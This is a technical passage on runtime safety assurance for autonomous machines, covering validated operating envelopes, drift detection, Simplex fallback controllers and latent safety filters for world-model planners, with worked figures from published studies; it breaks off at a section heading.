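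Mootz and colleagues then ran the planner with each filter in 150 new episodes. Without a filter, the ball reached its goal in 72 per cent of the 109 episodes where that was possible, but 48 per cent of all episodes ended in a collision. With the separate safety encoder, the ball still reached 72 per cent of the reachable goals, and collisions fell to 7 per cent. The filter on the planner's latent state reduced collisions to 4 per cent, but mostly by stopping the ball, which reached only 39 per cent of the reachable goals.

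The 2 per cent guarantee does not formally cover this last test, because the calibration hazards came from random actions and a planner chooses its actions deliberately. The guarantee also applies to individual hazards rather than whole runs. A run of 60 random actions would contain about ten hazards, and a filter with an independent 2 per cent chance of missing each one would accept at least one in about 18 per cent of runs. All the results come from one simulated maze and one type of world model, and Mootz and colleagues trained the planner's encoder and the jointly trained encoder only once each.

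An engineer who knows about a particular hazard can calibrate on it separately, but a 2 per cent miss rate requires at least 49 recorded cases of that hazard. A score computed from the planner's latent state is the same wherever the block is, so separate calibration would reduce the misses caused by the block only by refusing even more safe actions. Separate calibration also cannot cover a type of hazard that nobody has recorded.

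## Detecting when the system leaves its validated operating envelope

A calibrated error rate holds only while conditions resemble those in the calibration data, and an envelope check tests whether they still do. The check mostly uses quantities such as altitude, speed, load and temperature, which sensors measure before the model makes a prediction, so it can raise an alarm before the first bad prediction.

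### Intended, trained and demonstrated conditions

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its engineers intend it to work. The term comes from automated driving, and aviation regulators have adopted it. This domain often differs from the conditions that the training data cover, and from the validated operating envelope, which is the set of conditions in which tests have shown acceptable performance.

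Suppose a company intends a delivery drone to fly at up to 100 m in winds of up to 12 m/s. Its training flights reached 100 m, but only in winds below 8 m/s, and its acceptance tests stopped at 60 m. A monitor programmed with the intended limits would allow a flight at 90 m in a wind of 11 m/s, where the company has no training data or test results.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) illustrates the difference between a system's design domain and its training data with a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's design domain, but a rare European sign would be within it even if the training set had no photographs of that sign.

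*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses the idea of a model scope, the set of inputs on which the model is correct. Nobody can map the scope completely, because that would require the right answer for every possible input. Engineers test a sample of inputs and infer the validated envelope from the results. Dario and colleagues also compared intended conditions with training conditions in a public dataset for detecting runways during landing, and found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images (64 per cent) fell inside the approach path they had specified for the task.

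### Ranges and combinations

The simplest envelope is a list of ranges. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger et al., 2025) describes one from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) for a neural network that detects people on a landing site through a drone's downward camera. The drone may fly at up to 100 m and 15 m/s, but the network's domain is limited to heights of 20 to 50 m, speeds of at most 10 m/s and camera tilts of at most 10 degrees. From higher up, a person covers too few pixels, and speed can blur the image. The team chose these limits from the training data and engineering judgement, so tests still had to confirm them.

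Range checks are easy to read and verify, but they accept every combination of permitted values, including combinations that never appear in the data. If ten variables are each divided into five bins, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations of bins. A million samples could cover at most 10.2 per cent of them, and real samples cover far fewer because successive readings from one flight mostly fall in the same combinations.

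Some untested combinations of conditions are physically impossible, and engineers can often interpolate between tested ones if the system behaves smoothly. But they need a reason to believe that it does, and passing ten separate range checks does not provide one. Combinations matter because the safe limit for one variable can depend on another. In an aircraft's flight envelope, the example used in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023), the lowest speed at which the aircraft can stay in the air rises with its weight.

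A joint region, commonly the convex hull, can express such dependencies. The hull is the smallest convex region that contains all the tested points, so it also contains every straight line between them. If a drone has passed tests at 10 m/s with no payload and at 2 m/s with 2 kg, the hull excludes 10 m/s with 2 kg, which separate ranges for speed and payload would include. But the hull includes 6 m/s with 1 kg, halfway between the two tests, even if no one has tested that combination.

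In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), also at DLR, took recorded states for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, left out one region, and counted how often each type of envelope wrongly accepted points from that region. The convex hull accepted 54.7 per cent of the points, while their own method, which builds the envelope from small overlapping kernels, accepted 4.2 per cent.

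Each kernel is a bump centred on a recorded state. If dᵢ is the distance from the current state x to record i, measured in units of that kernel's width, the record contributes aᵢ = exp(−dᵢ²/2). The contributions combine as

a(x) = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − a_N).

One record at a distance of 1 gives a score a(x) of 0.61, two records at that distance give 0.85, and one record at a distance of 3 gives only 0.01. The system counts as inside the envelope while a(x) stays above a threshold, which Christensen and colleagues set by conformal prediction on held-out records. They can also enter points known to be outside the envelope, and the method then narrows nearby kernels until those points score low. Doing this for the omitted region cut wrong acceptances to 0.55 per cent.

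The method tends to reject points where data are sparse. With a threshold meant to exclude at most 10 per cent of new cases like the recorded ones, it accepted only 59 per cent of test points inside the known domain for vertical avoidance and 46 per cent for horizontal avoidance. The recorded flights did not cover large parts of either domain. Although these rejections are false alarms relative to the domain the designers intended, many are correct relative to the conditions in which the system has been demonstrated.

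Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their envelope shows where data are dense, so it includes any unsafe conditions that appear in the recordings. An engineer could reduce this problem by building the kernels only from test runs in which the model performed acceptably and treating failed runs as points outside the envelope. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) likewise derives a readable domain from the conditions in which an object detector works reliably, and 87 per cent of its validation samples fall inside that domain. It also uses a second monitor to catch the detector's remaining mistakes.

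For a world model, the envelope must also cover the proposed action. Even when a drone is in an ordinary state, its planner may choose a combination of motor commands that no test included.

### Distance in latent space

Camera images have no short list of variables to check, so many monitors measure distance between internal features instead. If the training data's latent states have mean μ and covariance Σ, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a new latent state z is

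D² = (z − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ).

This is the same calculation as the innovation test, but it uses the centre of the training data instead of the model's prediction. Torens and colleagues apply it to four properties of each image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges), which are easier to interpret than latent values.

Measuring distance from a single centre works badly when normal data form separate clusters. If a drone either hovers or cruises, the mean lies between the two, so a state the drone never enters gets the lowest distance. Measuring distance to the nearest few training examples avoids this, as does using a learned density model. But Ward and colleagues warn that density models can assign high likelihood to anomalous images. They single out normalizing flows, which tend to capture correlations between nearby pixels and miss what the image shows.

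Distance in latent space also doesn't reflect anything the encoder omits, such as the block missing from the planner's latent state in Mootz and colleagues' maze.

### Tests for slow drift

A machine's typical operating conditions can shift away from those in the validation tests while every reading stays inside the envelope. For example, a pump validated across the full range from 10 to 30 °C may now run almost entirely near 30 °C. Range checks do not detect this shift, but it breaks the exchangeability that conformal thresholds rely on.

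Drift tests compare a window of recent readings with a reference set. If the average of a variable shifts by 0.2 standard deviations, a single reading cannot reveal it. The mean of 225 independent readings has a standard error of 1/√225, or 0.067 standard deviations, so the shift is three standard errors and can be distinguished from noise. If conditions change so slowly that only one reading a minute is effectively independent, the window must last nearly four hours.

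A test on the mean misses changes in spread. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares whole distributions. For each value, it compares the share of readings below that value in the window and in the reference, then takes the largest difference. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes a general version that raises an alert when the distance between the operating and training distributions exceeds a threshold. With very large windows, these tests flag even tiny shifts. With a million independent readings, a shift in the mean of 0.003 standard deviations is three standard errors. Engineers should therefore set a minimum size of shift that matters, as well as a level of statistical significance. They should also keep the reference fixed, because updating it with recent data will hide a slow drift.

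*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) treats drift in prediction errors as a change-point detection problem. The errors follow one distribution until an unknown time and another afterwards, and the monitor is designed to detect the change quickly while keeping the mean time between false alarms long. This is difficult for vehicles because normal errors also vary with the traffic and the road.

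### Margins, hysteresis and early warning

An alarm at the edge of the envelope comes too late, because the machine keeps moving while it responds. The alarm should come earlier, by a margin that covers the distance travelled during the response and the sensor's error. For example, if a drone has been tested up to 50 m, climbs at 2 m/s and needs 3 seconds for a handover, it will climb 6 m during the handover. If its altimeter may also be off by 1 m, the alarm should come at 50 − 1 − 6 = 43 m.

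A single threshold also causes rapid switching when a machine operates close to it. With hysteresis, the monitor uses a stricter limit for returning than for leaving. For example, the drone switches away from its learned controller at 43 m and returns to it only below 40 m. Torens and colleagues recommend several warning levels before the exit, so the pilot has time to prepare. Their geofence display, for instance, turns from green to orange near a boundary and to red outside it.

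An unnoticed exit from the envelope may have no immediate effect. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a hypothetical automated vehicle that can still drive normally outside its domain but can no longer bring itself to a safe stop. The danger becomes apparent only when something else fails. The envelope must therefore include the conditions the fallback needs, which may be narrower than those the main controller needs. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) argues that exits are inevitable in open surroundings, so a vehicle's safety case must cover detecting an exit and responding to it.

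A monitor can also estimate the time left before an exit. For one variable, this is the distance to the limit divided by the speed towards it, so a drone at 40 m climbing at 2 m/s has five seconds before it reaches a 50 m limit. A world model could forecast the exit in more detail, but its rollout would head into thinly covered conditions, where hallucinations are most likely. The simple estimate is a useful backup because it does not depend on the model. *Towards the Monitoring of Operational Design Domains using Temporal Scene Analysis* (Anilkumar Girija, Christensen and colleagues, 2024) proposes another method for neural-network collision avoidance. The method divides known scenarios into momentary scenes and recombines them into further scenarios that an aircraft might encounter.

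### Variables that no sensor shows

Changes in friction, payload or wear can take a machine outside its validated envelope without affecting anything its camera records. *Physically Viable World Models* (Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues, 2026) presents simulated benchmarks for this problem, which keep the visible scene or the action nearly fixed and vary the underlying physics. A ball rolls down a ramp into a tower of wood or steel blocks, a robot pushes a wall over floors with different friction, and a robot arm pours liquids of different viscosity.

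The tests covered three kinds of model. GPT-5.5, a language model that accepts images, had to predict the outcome from a single picture. When the prompt specified the ball's material and the collision, the model usually named the relevant effects but often missed the result. It predicted that a jelly wall would deform or slide when the wall toppled, and it often said a cup might tip and spill when the cup did both. LTX-2, a video generator, produced smooth videos in which the ball and cup did not collide correctly. V-JEPA 2-AC planned pushes against a wall, but its plans did not adapt reliably when the wall became concrete.

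Thorpe and colleagues report these results as examples, without error rates, so there is little evidence here of how often such failures occur. The underlying argument is stronger than the tests. If two situations produce identical images, a monitor that uses only those images gives both the same score and must accept or reject them together. A better encoder would help when the latent state has lost a visible block, but it cannot recover friction from an image that contains no sign of it. Full measurements of the state, suitable interactions or strong physical assumptions can reveal hidden properties, and Thorpe and colleagues do not claim otherwise.

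Online parameter estimation infers the missing value from the machine's response. In the pouring example, the robot first makes a standard test pour. It then simulates pours at different viscosities and compares them with the observed pour on how quickly the receiving glass fills, how much liquid remains, how much spills and when the first liquid arrives. The robot uses the best-matching viscosity to choose the motion for the next pour, which aims to transfer half the liquid. Honey requires a longer tilt than water. If the estimate is too uncertain to determine the motion, the robot can instead stop when the glass reaches the target level. The unknown liquid was simulated, so the test does not show how well the method would work with a real liquid and an imperfect simulator.

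Different causes can also produce the same response. Suppose a hovering drone needs a commanded thrust of 24.5 newtons, which normally means a mass of 2.5 kg. A 2.25 kg drone whose worn propellers deliver 10 per cent less thrust than commanded would need the same command. Weighing the payload before take-off would distinguish the two cases, but climbing harder would not, because vertical acceleration depends only on the ratio of delivered thrust to mass, which is the same in both cases for any given command.

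Some properties can be measured only when the machine operates close to a limit. If a car brakes at 2 m/s² without skidding, the friction coefficient is at least 0.2, but the road may not support an emergency stop at 7 m/s². Braking harder would test this but might cause a skid, so probing actions need their own safety limits. Ma and colleagues describe a loaded humanoid robot that could test its footing before committing its weight, and wait or change route if the evidence is poor.

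Once the monitor has estimated a quantity such as a drone's payload, it can check the estimate and its uncertainty against the envelope, as it does for other variables. If tests covered payloads up to 2.2 kg and the estimate is 2.0 ± 0.3 kg, the monitor cannot confirm that the drone is inside the envelope.

### How well published monitors work

Torens and colleagues made 12 test flights, 11 of them with mannequins on the ground to stand in for people, and deliberately left the design domain on several flights. On 587 labelled images, the network's precision (the share of its detections that were real) was 0.74 and its recall (the share of mannequins it found) was 0.51. On the images inside the domain, precision was 0.96 and recall was 0.87. The domain's limits clearly separated easier conditions from harder ones, but the network still missed about one mannequin in eight within them, and in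 real use a miss could lead the aircraft to land on a person.

On the last flight, the team put layers of adhesive tape over the lens to blur the image. Altitude, speed and tilt were all within range, so the monitor could detect the fault only from the image properties. The edge measure was at most 0.01 on the taped flight and at least 0.1 on the others, so it distinguished this one kind of blur perfectly. The monitor was not connected to the autopilot, and the study does not report a false-alarm rate.

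Dario and colleagues do measure false alarms. Their runway detector was wrong on 20.2 per cent of 2,212 simulated landing images. They tested three monitors. The domain monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude, the image monitor checks the same four properties that the DLR team checked, and the feature monitor checks whether the network's internal values resemble those of correct detections. Dividing their results by the numbers of wrong and correct images gives these rates.

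| Monitor | Detector errors caught | Correct images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Internal features | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

Rejecting images at random would give equal figures in both columns. On these images, the domain and image monitors did little better than random rejection, and only the feature monitor was clearly informative. On deliberately corrupted images, the image monitor caught far more errors, but often by rejecting almost everything. In medium fog, it caught 76 per cent of errors and rejected 79 per cent of correct images. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors reject too much to be used in safety-critical systems yet.

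When errors are rare, a smaller share of the images a monitor rejects contain one. With all three monitors, that share was about 24 per cent. It would fall to about 1.2 per cent if the detector were wrong on only 1 per cent of images and the monitors' detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a monitor's precision at the failure rate expected in service. Both studies concern object detectors, so they are only indirect evidence about monitors for world models.

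These figures support a common objection to envelope monitoring, that the familiarity of an input does not determine whether the system is safe. For example, a model may handle a new shade of runway perfectly and fail on an ordinary one. In a related argument, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither high uncertainty nor a large distance between features is the same as being out of distribution, and that larger models and more data do not remove the mismatch.

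Novelty is a poor predictor of error, so an envelope alarm means only that the test results no longer apply. That is a good reason to slow down or gather more information, and it may justify a full stop if an error would be catastrophic. Some safety filters, such as UNISafe, go further and treat unfamiliar states as unsafe, which prevents some accidents but also blocks actions that would have worked. Inside the envelope, the machine still needs physical and confidence checks, because it can pass its tests and still make errors.

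### Widening the envelope after deployment

Operators usually want to extend the envelope once a machine is in service, and the monitor's alarms show where the envelope is too narrow. In *Towards Runtime Detection of Novel Traffic Situations*, Saxena, Grundt and colleagues aim to identify new situations while a vehicle is driving, so that developers can use the recordings when deciding whether to extend its domain. The recordings alone do not justify an extension, because adding them to a kernel-based envelope would expand the permitted region around every recorded situation, even where the model had performed poorly.

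A world model's predictions can be scored without human labels, so engineers can run it in the new conditions while a pilot or trusted controller remains in charge, and compare each prediction with what happened. This tests the model only on the actions that the pilot or controller chose, and a planner may choose others. The next step is to let the planner act in a slightly larger region, with a fallback ready, and extend the limit in small increments.

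The number of runs needed depends on the failure rate that engineers want to rule out. If n independent runs all succeed and (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, engineers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p. Ruling out a rate of 1 per cent takes 299 runs without a failure, and ruling out 0.1 per cent takes 2,995. If engineers use this method to raise a drone's limit from 50 to 60 m, the runs must take place between those two limits and include the winds and payloads expected there.

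In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), a robot detects a change when its world model's errors in predicting observations or rewards cross a threshold, and then retrains while operating. Retraining may restore performance in the new conditions, but the earlier tests were of a different model. Ma and colleagues warn that new sensors, control policies or operating conditions can also invalidate past experience. After retraining, engineers need to repeat the original tests as well as the new ones and recalibrate every threshold that uses the model's outputs. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* recommends validating a world model for its intended use and measuring safe performance at the boundaries of its demonstrated competence. Retraining may narrow those boundaries even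 if it improves the model's average accuracy.

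## From alarm to safe action: filters and fallback controllers

An alarm prevents harm only if the machine then does something safer than what it was about to do. The standard architecture for this is run-time assurance. A complex controller, which may plan with a world model, proposes an action. A monitor checks the proposal, and a switch either passes it to the motors or replaces it with the output of a fallback controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that the safety parts do not depend on how the complex controller works, so engineers can change that controller without reverifying them. Engineers lose this advantage if the monitor relies on the same world model as the controller.

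### The Simplex design

Lui Sha called his version of this architecture Simplex and summed it up as "using simplicity to control complexity". *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains it with two sorting programs. One is fast but too complicated to verify, and the other is slow but proven correct. The fast program may rearrange the items in a list but not change them, and it has a time limit. One pass through its output shows whether the items are in order. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final result is correct whatever errors the fast program contains.

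With a physical machine, there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha's solution is to allow a doubtful command as long as the simple controller could still recover from the state that follows. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule as a formula:

u = u_des if the predicted next state is in the safe set, and u = u_b otherwise.

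Here u_des is the command that the complex controller wants and u_b is the fallback's command.

Sha's main example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated and specific to that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can stabilise. The unverified component can also be a person, such as a surgical patient who presses a button to get more morphine from a pump, which has to remain safe whatever the patient does.

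For such a design, engineers must verify that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple fallback, that the fallback always runs in time, and that it works correctly under every fault the design allows for. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) relaxes the last requirement by using run-time checks instead of advance proof that the fallback is safe, so engineers can use a neural network as the fallback.

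### The recoverable set

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that break no rule from states that are safe. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but it cannot stop in time. The recoverable set contains only the states from which the fallback still avoids failure. This set depends on the fallback, so better brakes make it larger.

Nobody can simulate a fallback forever. Mootz and colleagues use a finite test, which runs the fallback for H steps from the current state x₀. The state is recoverable if

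x₀, x₁, …, x_H are all outside F, and x_H is in T.

F is the set of failures. T is a set of failure-free states, such as standing still away from obstacles, that the machine never leaves while the fallback is in control. If x₀ passes the test, so does x₁, because the rollout from x₁ is the rollout from x₀ without its first state and with one more step inside T. A machine therefore never fails if it starts in the recoverable set and switches to the fallback whenever a proposed action would take it outside that set.

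This argument holds only if every prediction is right. Hobbs and colleagues warn that safety guarantees derived from a model become invalid when the real machine's behavior differs significantly from the model's. Engineers can allow for a known range of disturbances, such as gusts up to a given speed, but this shrinks the recoverable set.

### The time budget

If the fallback is to brake, the machine is recoverable when the clear distance ahead is at least

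d = vτ + v²/(2a) + m,

where v is the speed, τ is the delay before braking starts, a is the deceleration and m is a safety margin. Consider a drone that flies at 10 m/s, takes 0.3 seconds to detect a danger and brakes at 5 m/s². It travels 3 m before braking and 10 m while braking, so it needs 13 m even without a margin. If the monitor raises its first warning when a wall is 12 m away, braking cannot prevent the collision.

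The delay includes any time the monitor spends collecting evidence. Waiting for 16 prediction steps at 20 Hz would add 0.8 seconds, and the drone would then need 21 m to stop. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so even without that added delay, the drone would need 46 m to stop from 20 m/s. If its sensors have a range of only 10 m, it should fly no faster than about 8.6 m/s.

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a review, applies the same calculation to a warehouse robot. At 1.2 m/s, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking at 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m, the robot needs 0.95 m of clear floor to stop safely. If something blocks its view and it can confirm only 0.8 m, the monitor should reject the movement, regardless of the planner's confidence.

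A filter can also adjust a command instead of replacing it. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that choose the safe command closest to the one proposed. One common kind, based on a control barrier function, could limit the drone's speed towards a wall to α times its distance from the wall. With α = 0.5 per second, the drone may approach at up to 10 m/s from 20 m away but only 6.5 m/s from 13 m, so it slows gradually and avoids an emergency stop.

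### Latent safety filters

Engineers can write equations for braking, but they have no usable equation for how sweets spill from an open bag. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a latent safety filter that learns what counts as failure from labelled images and uses a world model to work out which states lead to it. The filter has three parts.

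1. **A margin function, l(z).** A network learns to give a positive number for latent states in which nothing has gone wrong, and a negative number for failures.
2. **A value function, V(z) = min{l(z), max_a V(z′)}.** Here z′ is the latent state that the world model predicts after action a. The value is the lowest margin the machine will reach if it always takes the safest action.
3. **A switching rule.** The filter allows the proposed action if V(z′) > δ, where δ is a small safety margin. Otherwise it substitutes the action with the highest value.

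Suppose a robot has bumped a block, which is tipping but has not yet fallen. The margin l(z) might still be 1. If even the best action leads to a state with a value of −0.5, then V(z) = min{1, −0.5} = −0.5, so the robot can no longer prevent the failure.

An exact solution would require a value for every possible latent state, which is impractical when the state has 544 dimensions, as it does in one of Nakamura and colleagues' models. They therefore use reinforcement learning to train a network that estimates the value and, for robot arms, a second network that chooses the safest action. Both learn from the world model's rollouts.

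In one simulated test, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. In an example where the red blocks fell, the value function turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip, but the margin function detected failure only at step 28, once they were down. Over 50 attempts, the filter cut failures from 36 to 20 per cent. On a real arm, a controller trained on poor demonstrations often spilled about 85 per cent of a bag of sweets. With the filter, all but one of its spills were less than 5 per cent of the bag.

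This design uses neural networks for both the monitor and the fallback, unlike Sha's. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) does the same for a walking robot, with a learned safety policy that chooses high-level commands. Neither fallback has a service record comparable to that of the 747's control laws.

### A value learned inside the model it guards

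The central weakness of a latent safety filter is that its value function comes from the same world model whose mistakes the filter is supposed to catch. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can offer assurance only "in its representation of the world". In one test, they trained a car's world model on data with no right turns, and the resulting filter classified states as unsafe when the car could avoid the obstacle only by turning right.

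That mistake was on the side of caution, but the opposite can happen too. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example of a car whose training data included no trips into one of the forbidden regions. When a rollout took the car into that region, the predicted images showed it jumping to a safe place. A value function trained on such rollouts can rate driving into the hazard as safe.

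Researchers have proposed three main repairs, each using a different signal to judge when the model is unreliable.

### UNISafe: treating unfamiliar states as failures

Seo and colleagues' method, UNISafe, adds an ensemble of networks that predict the next latent state. Each network predicts a mean and a variance. The signal u is the uncertainty of the combined prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual ones, which leaves mainly the disagreement between networks and removes noise that they all predict. Conformal prediction on normal runs sets a limit ε, and the margin function becomes

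min{l(z), κ(ε − u)},

where κ is a positive constant. When u exceeds ε, the margin is negative, so training treats an unfamiliar transition like a spill or a fallen block. The fallback therefore also learns to avoid unfamiliar states, where its own actions would be less reliable.

Seo and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated attempts to pull the middle block from a stack of three. Failures fell from 41 per cent without a filter to 30 per cent with the original latent filter and 20 per cent with UNISafe. UNISafe also intervened more often, about 38 per cent of the time compared with 7 per cent, and attempts that ran out of time rose from 1 to 8 per cent. A version that did not separate disagreement from noise had slightly fewer failures (18 per cent), but 28 per cent of its attempts ran out of time.

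The models in an ensemble can still all make the same wrong prediction, and Seo and colleagues acknowledge that predictions may be wrong even in familiar conditions. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* reports an example from a driving simulator, where a world model's rollouts lost information about obstacles. Ensemble disagreement detected the obstacles with an AUC of 0.52, about the same as guessing.

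### ACoFi: adapting the switching threshold

Huriot and colleagues keep the original value function and adapt the threshold, in a method called ACoFi. Before each action, the value function gives an estimate Q of how safe the action is. After the next observation, the filter calculates an updated estimate R and records

S = max{Q − R, 0}.

The score is positive only when the situation turns out worse than the first estimate. Adaptive conformal inference converts past scores into an allowance q, which raises the threshold the next action must pass. The filter therefore switches to the fallback sooner after a series of overoptimistic estimates.

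In a simulated driving task with 25 runs of 1,000 steps, the value function rated an average of 287 steps per run as unsafe without a filter, 140 with a fixed threshold and 20 to 54 with ACoFi, depending on its target error rate. The car reached 5.9 goals per run without a filter, 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 to 1.3 with ACoFi, so most of the drop came from using a filter at all rather than from adapting it.

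The violations in these results are judged by the learned value function and are not actual collisions. If that function is wrong about a hazard, both the filter and the test can miss it. Huriot and colleagues state that ACoFi does not certify the fallback as safe.

### Cao and Bansal: planning for the measured error

Cao and Bansal use the latent prediction error as their signal. Adaptive conformal inference converts recent errors into a radius q. The filter then searches for the lowest value within that distance of the next predicted state:

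V̄(ẑ) = min V(z), over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ min(q, q_max).

The switching rule uses V̄ in place of V. The cap q_max, set from calibration runs, limits how far the search can go into latent states that may not correspond to any physical state. The filter starts each run with the largest radius and adjusts it as measurements arrive.

Suppose the predicted state has a value of 0.5, the value falls by 0.4 per unit of distance in the worst direction, and δ is 0.15. With a radius of 0.5, the worst value is 0.3 and the action goes ahead. With a radius of 1.5, it is −0.1 and the fallback takes over.

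| | UNISafe | ACoFi | Cao and Bansal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Disagreement among added networks | Fall in estimated safety after an action | Gap between predicted and observed latent states |
| What it changes | The margin function, during training | The threshold, during operation | The estimated value, during operation |
| Can respond before the first bad prediction | Yes | No | No |
| Main blind spot | Errors the networks share | Errors built into the value function | Hazards the encoder drops |

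### Tests of the three repairs

Cao and Bansal first compared the methods on a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle. The world model had trained on 1,500 runs at normal speed, and the test added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. In the example they show, the car hit the obstacle with the original latent filter, UNISafe and ACoFi. UNISafe's disagreement signal hardly changed when the car entered the zone and stayed below its threshold until the collision. ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps because the value function's updated estimates were no worse than its earlier ones. Cao and Bansal's filter monitors the latent prediction error, which rose sharply on entry, so it took over early enough to steer away.

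This example suits the method because the change in speed shows up in the next observation, which leaves time to react. In the second, harder test, a simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model was trained on 1,714 safe runs and 1,286 failures. Under familiar conditions, the filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the others.

Cao and Bansal then disrupted the model by changing the length of its time step or feeding it old observations. Their filter still had the highest success rate, and far fewer failures than ACoFi or the original filter. UNISafe had the fewest failures, but often because the arm stalled. UNISafe kept classifying states as unfamiliar and calling the fallback, which could not return the arm to familiar conditions. Cao and Bansal's filter also left more tasks unfinished than before the disruptions, partly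 because the main controller had not been trained to resume after an intervention. They argue that an unfinished task is better than a broken vase, since the robot can try again.

In the hardware test, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. For each of three conditions, Cao and Bansal took 20 recorded command sequences that had succeeded and 20 that had failed, and replayed all 40 with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs.

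- **Familiar throws.** All four filters prevented a substantial number of failures.
- **Forceful throws.** The original filter and ACoFi prevented few failures. UNISafe and Cao and Bansal's filter prevented many.
- **Old observations.** The model received images that were ten steps old, or about two thirds of a second. The best competing filter prevented half as many failures as Cao and Bansal's. Old images can look perfectly familiar, which probably explains UNISafe's weak response.

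Replays make the comparison fair because every filter receives the same commands. But the commands do not change in response to the arm's motion, so the test could not reproduce the stalling seen in simulation.

Searching for the worst value also takes time. Cao and Bansal's filter took an average of 39.59 milliseconds per step on a powerful graphics card, compared with 17 to 18 for the others. At 15 Hz, each step lasts about 67 milliseconds, which leaves about 27 milliseconds for everything else. The average does not show whether the slowest steps meet the deadline.

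### How loose the guarantee is

Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error can exceed the search region. With the simulated arm's settings, there is at least a 95 per cent probability that this happens in no more than

20% + 10% + 17/T

of a run's T steps. The 20 per cent is the target error rate of the adaptive radius, and the 10 per cent allows for errors beyond the cap. The last term covers the time the method needs to adapt. The limit is therefore about 30 per cent for a very long run and 47 per cent for a run of 100 steps. With the hardware settings, it is 45 per cent plus 17/T, and the probability falls to 75 per cent.

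Over a long run, the state should also fall outside the region in at least about 20 per cent of steps, because adaptive conformal inference raises the error rate when it is below target as well as lowering it when it is above. Many of these steps will be harmless, since a state outside the region may still be safe. But a state inside the region can be dangerous if the value function is wrong there. The theorem limits prediction errors rather than accidents, and Cao and Bansal say their method provides no formal safety guarantee.

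The theorem also assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs. The filter can break this assumption by taking recovery actions that the calibration runs did not include.

Their results are still the best evidence that measured error can reveal mistakes that the other two signals miss. UNISafe, however, acts before a bad prediction, so a designer might combine the two methods. Nobody has tested whether the combination would stall as often as UNISafe does alone.

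### A veto before contact

A monitor can avoid a complicated recovery by acting before the machine commits to an action. *ContactGuard* (Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, 2026) does this for robot grasps. The robot's controller plans a block of actions at a time, and ContactGuard scans each block for a command to close the gripper. Half a second before the gripper is due to close, a world model predicts the latent state half a second after closure. A simple classifier estimates the chance of failure from that prediction, and the monitor cancels the grasp if the chance is too high. Each check takes about 22 milliseconds, which fits within one control step at 30 Hz.

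Zheng and colleagues ran 50 live attempts with each of four objects. When the monitor flagged a grasp, the robot paused and then continued, so they could see whether the grasp failed.

| Object | Failures caught | Successful grasps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cup | 88% | 8% |
| Box | 100% | 25% |
| Pencil | 86% | 11% |
| Towel | 76% | 4% |

The monitor responds to the planned action as well as the scene. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the actions from a successful grasp with actions from a failed one but kept the images the same, the estimated chance of failure rose in 64 to 94 per cent of cases, depending on the object. The classifier learns from the world model's predictions, so it may recognise a likely failure even when the predicted outcome is inaccurate.

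Nearly half of the attempts in this test failed. If only 5 per cent of box grasps failed, and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 17 per cent of the cancelled grasps would have failed if allowed to continue. Cancelling a grasp does little harm, because the gripper is open and has not touched the object. But ContactGuard cannot finish the task afterwards, and Zheng and colleagues leave recovery to a separate system.

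### When stopping is dangerous

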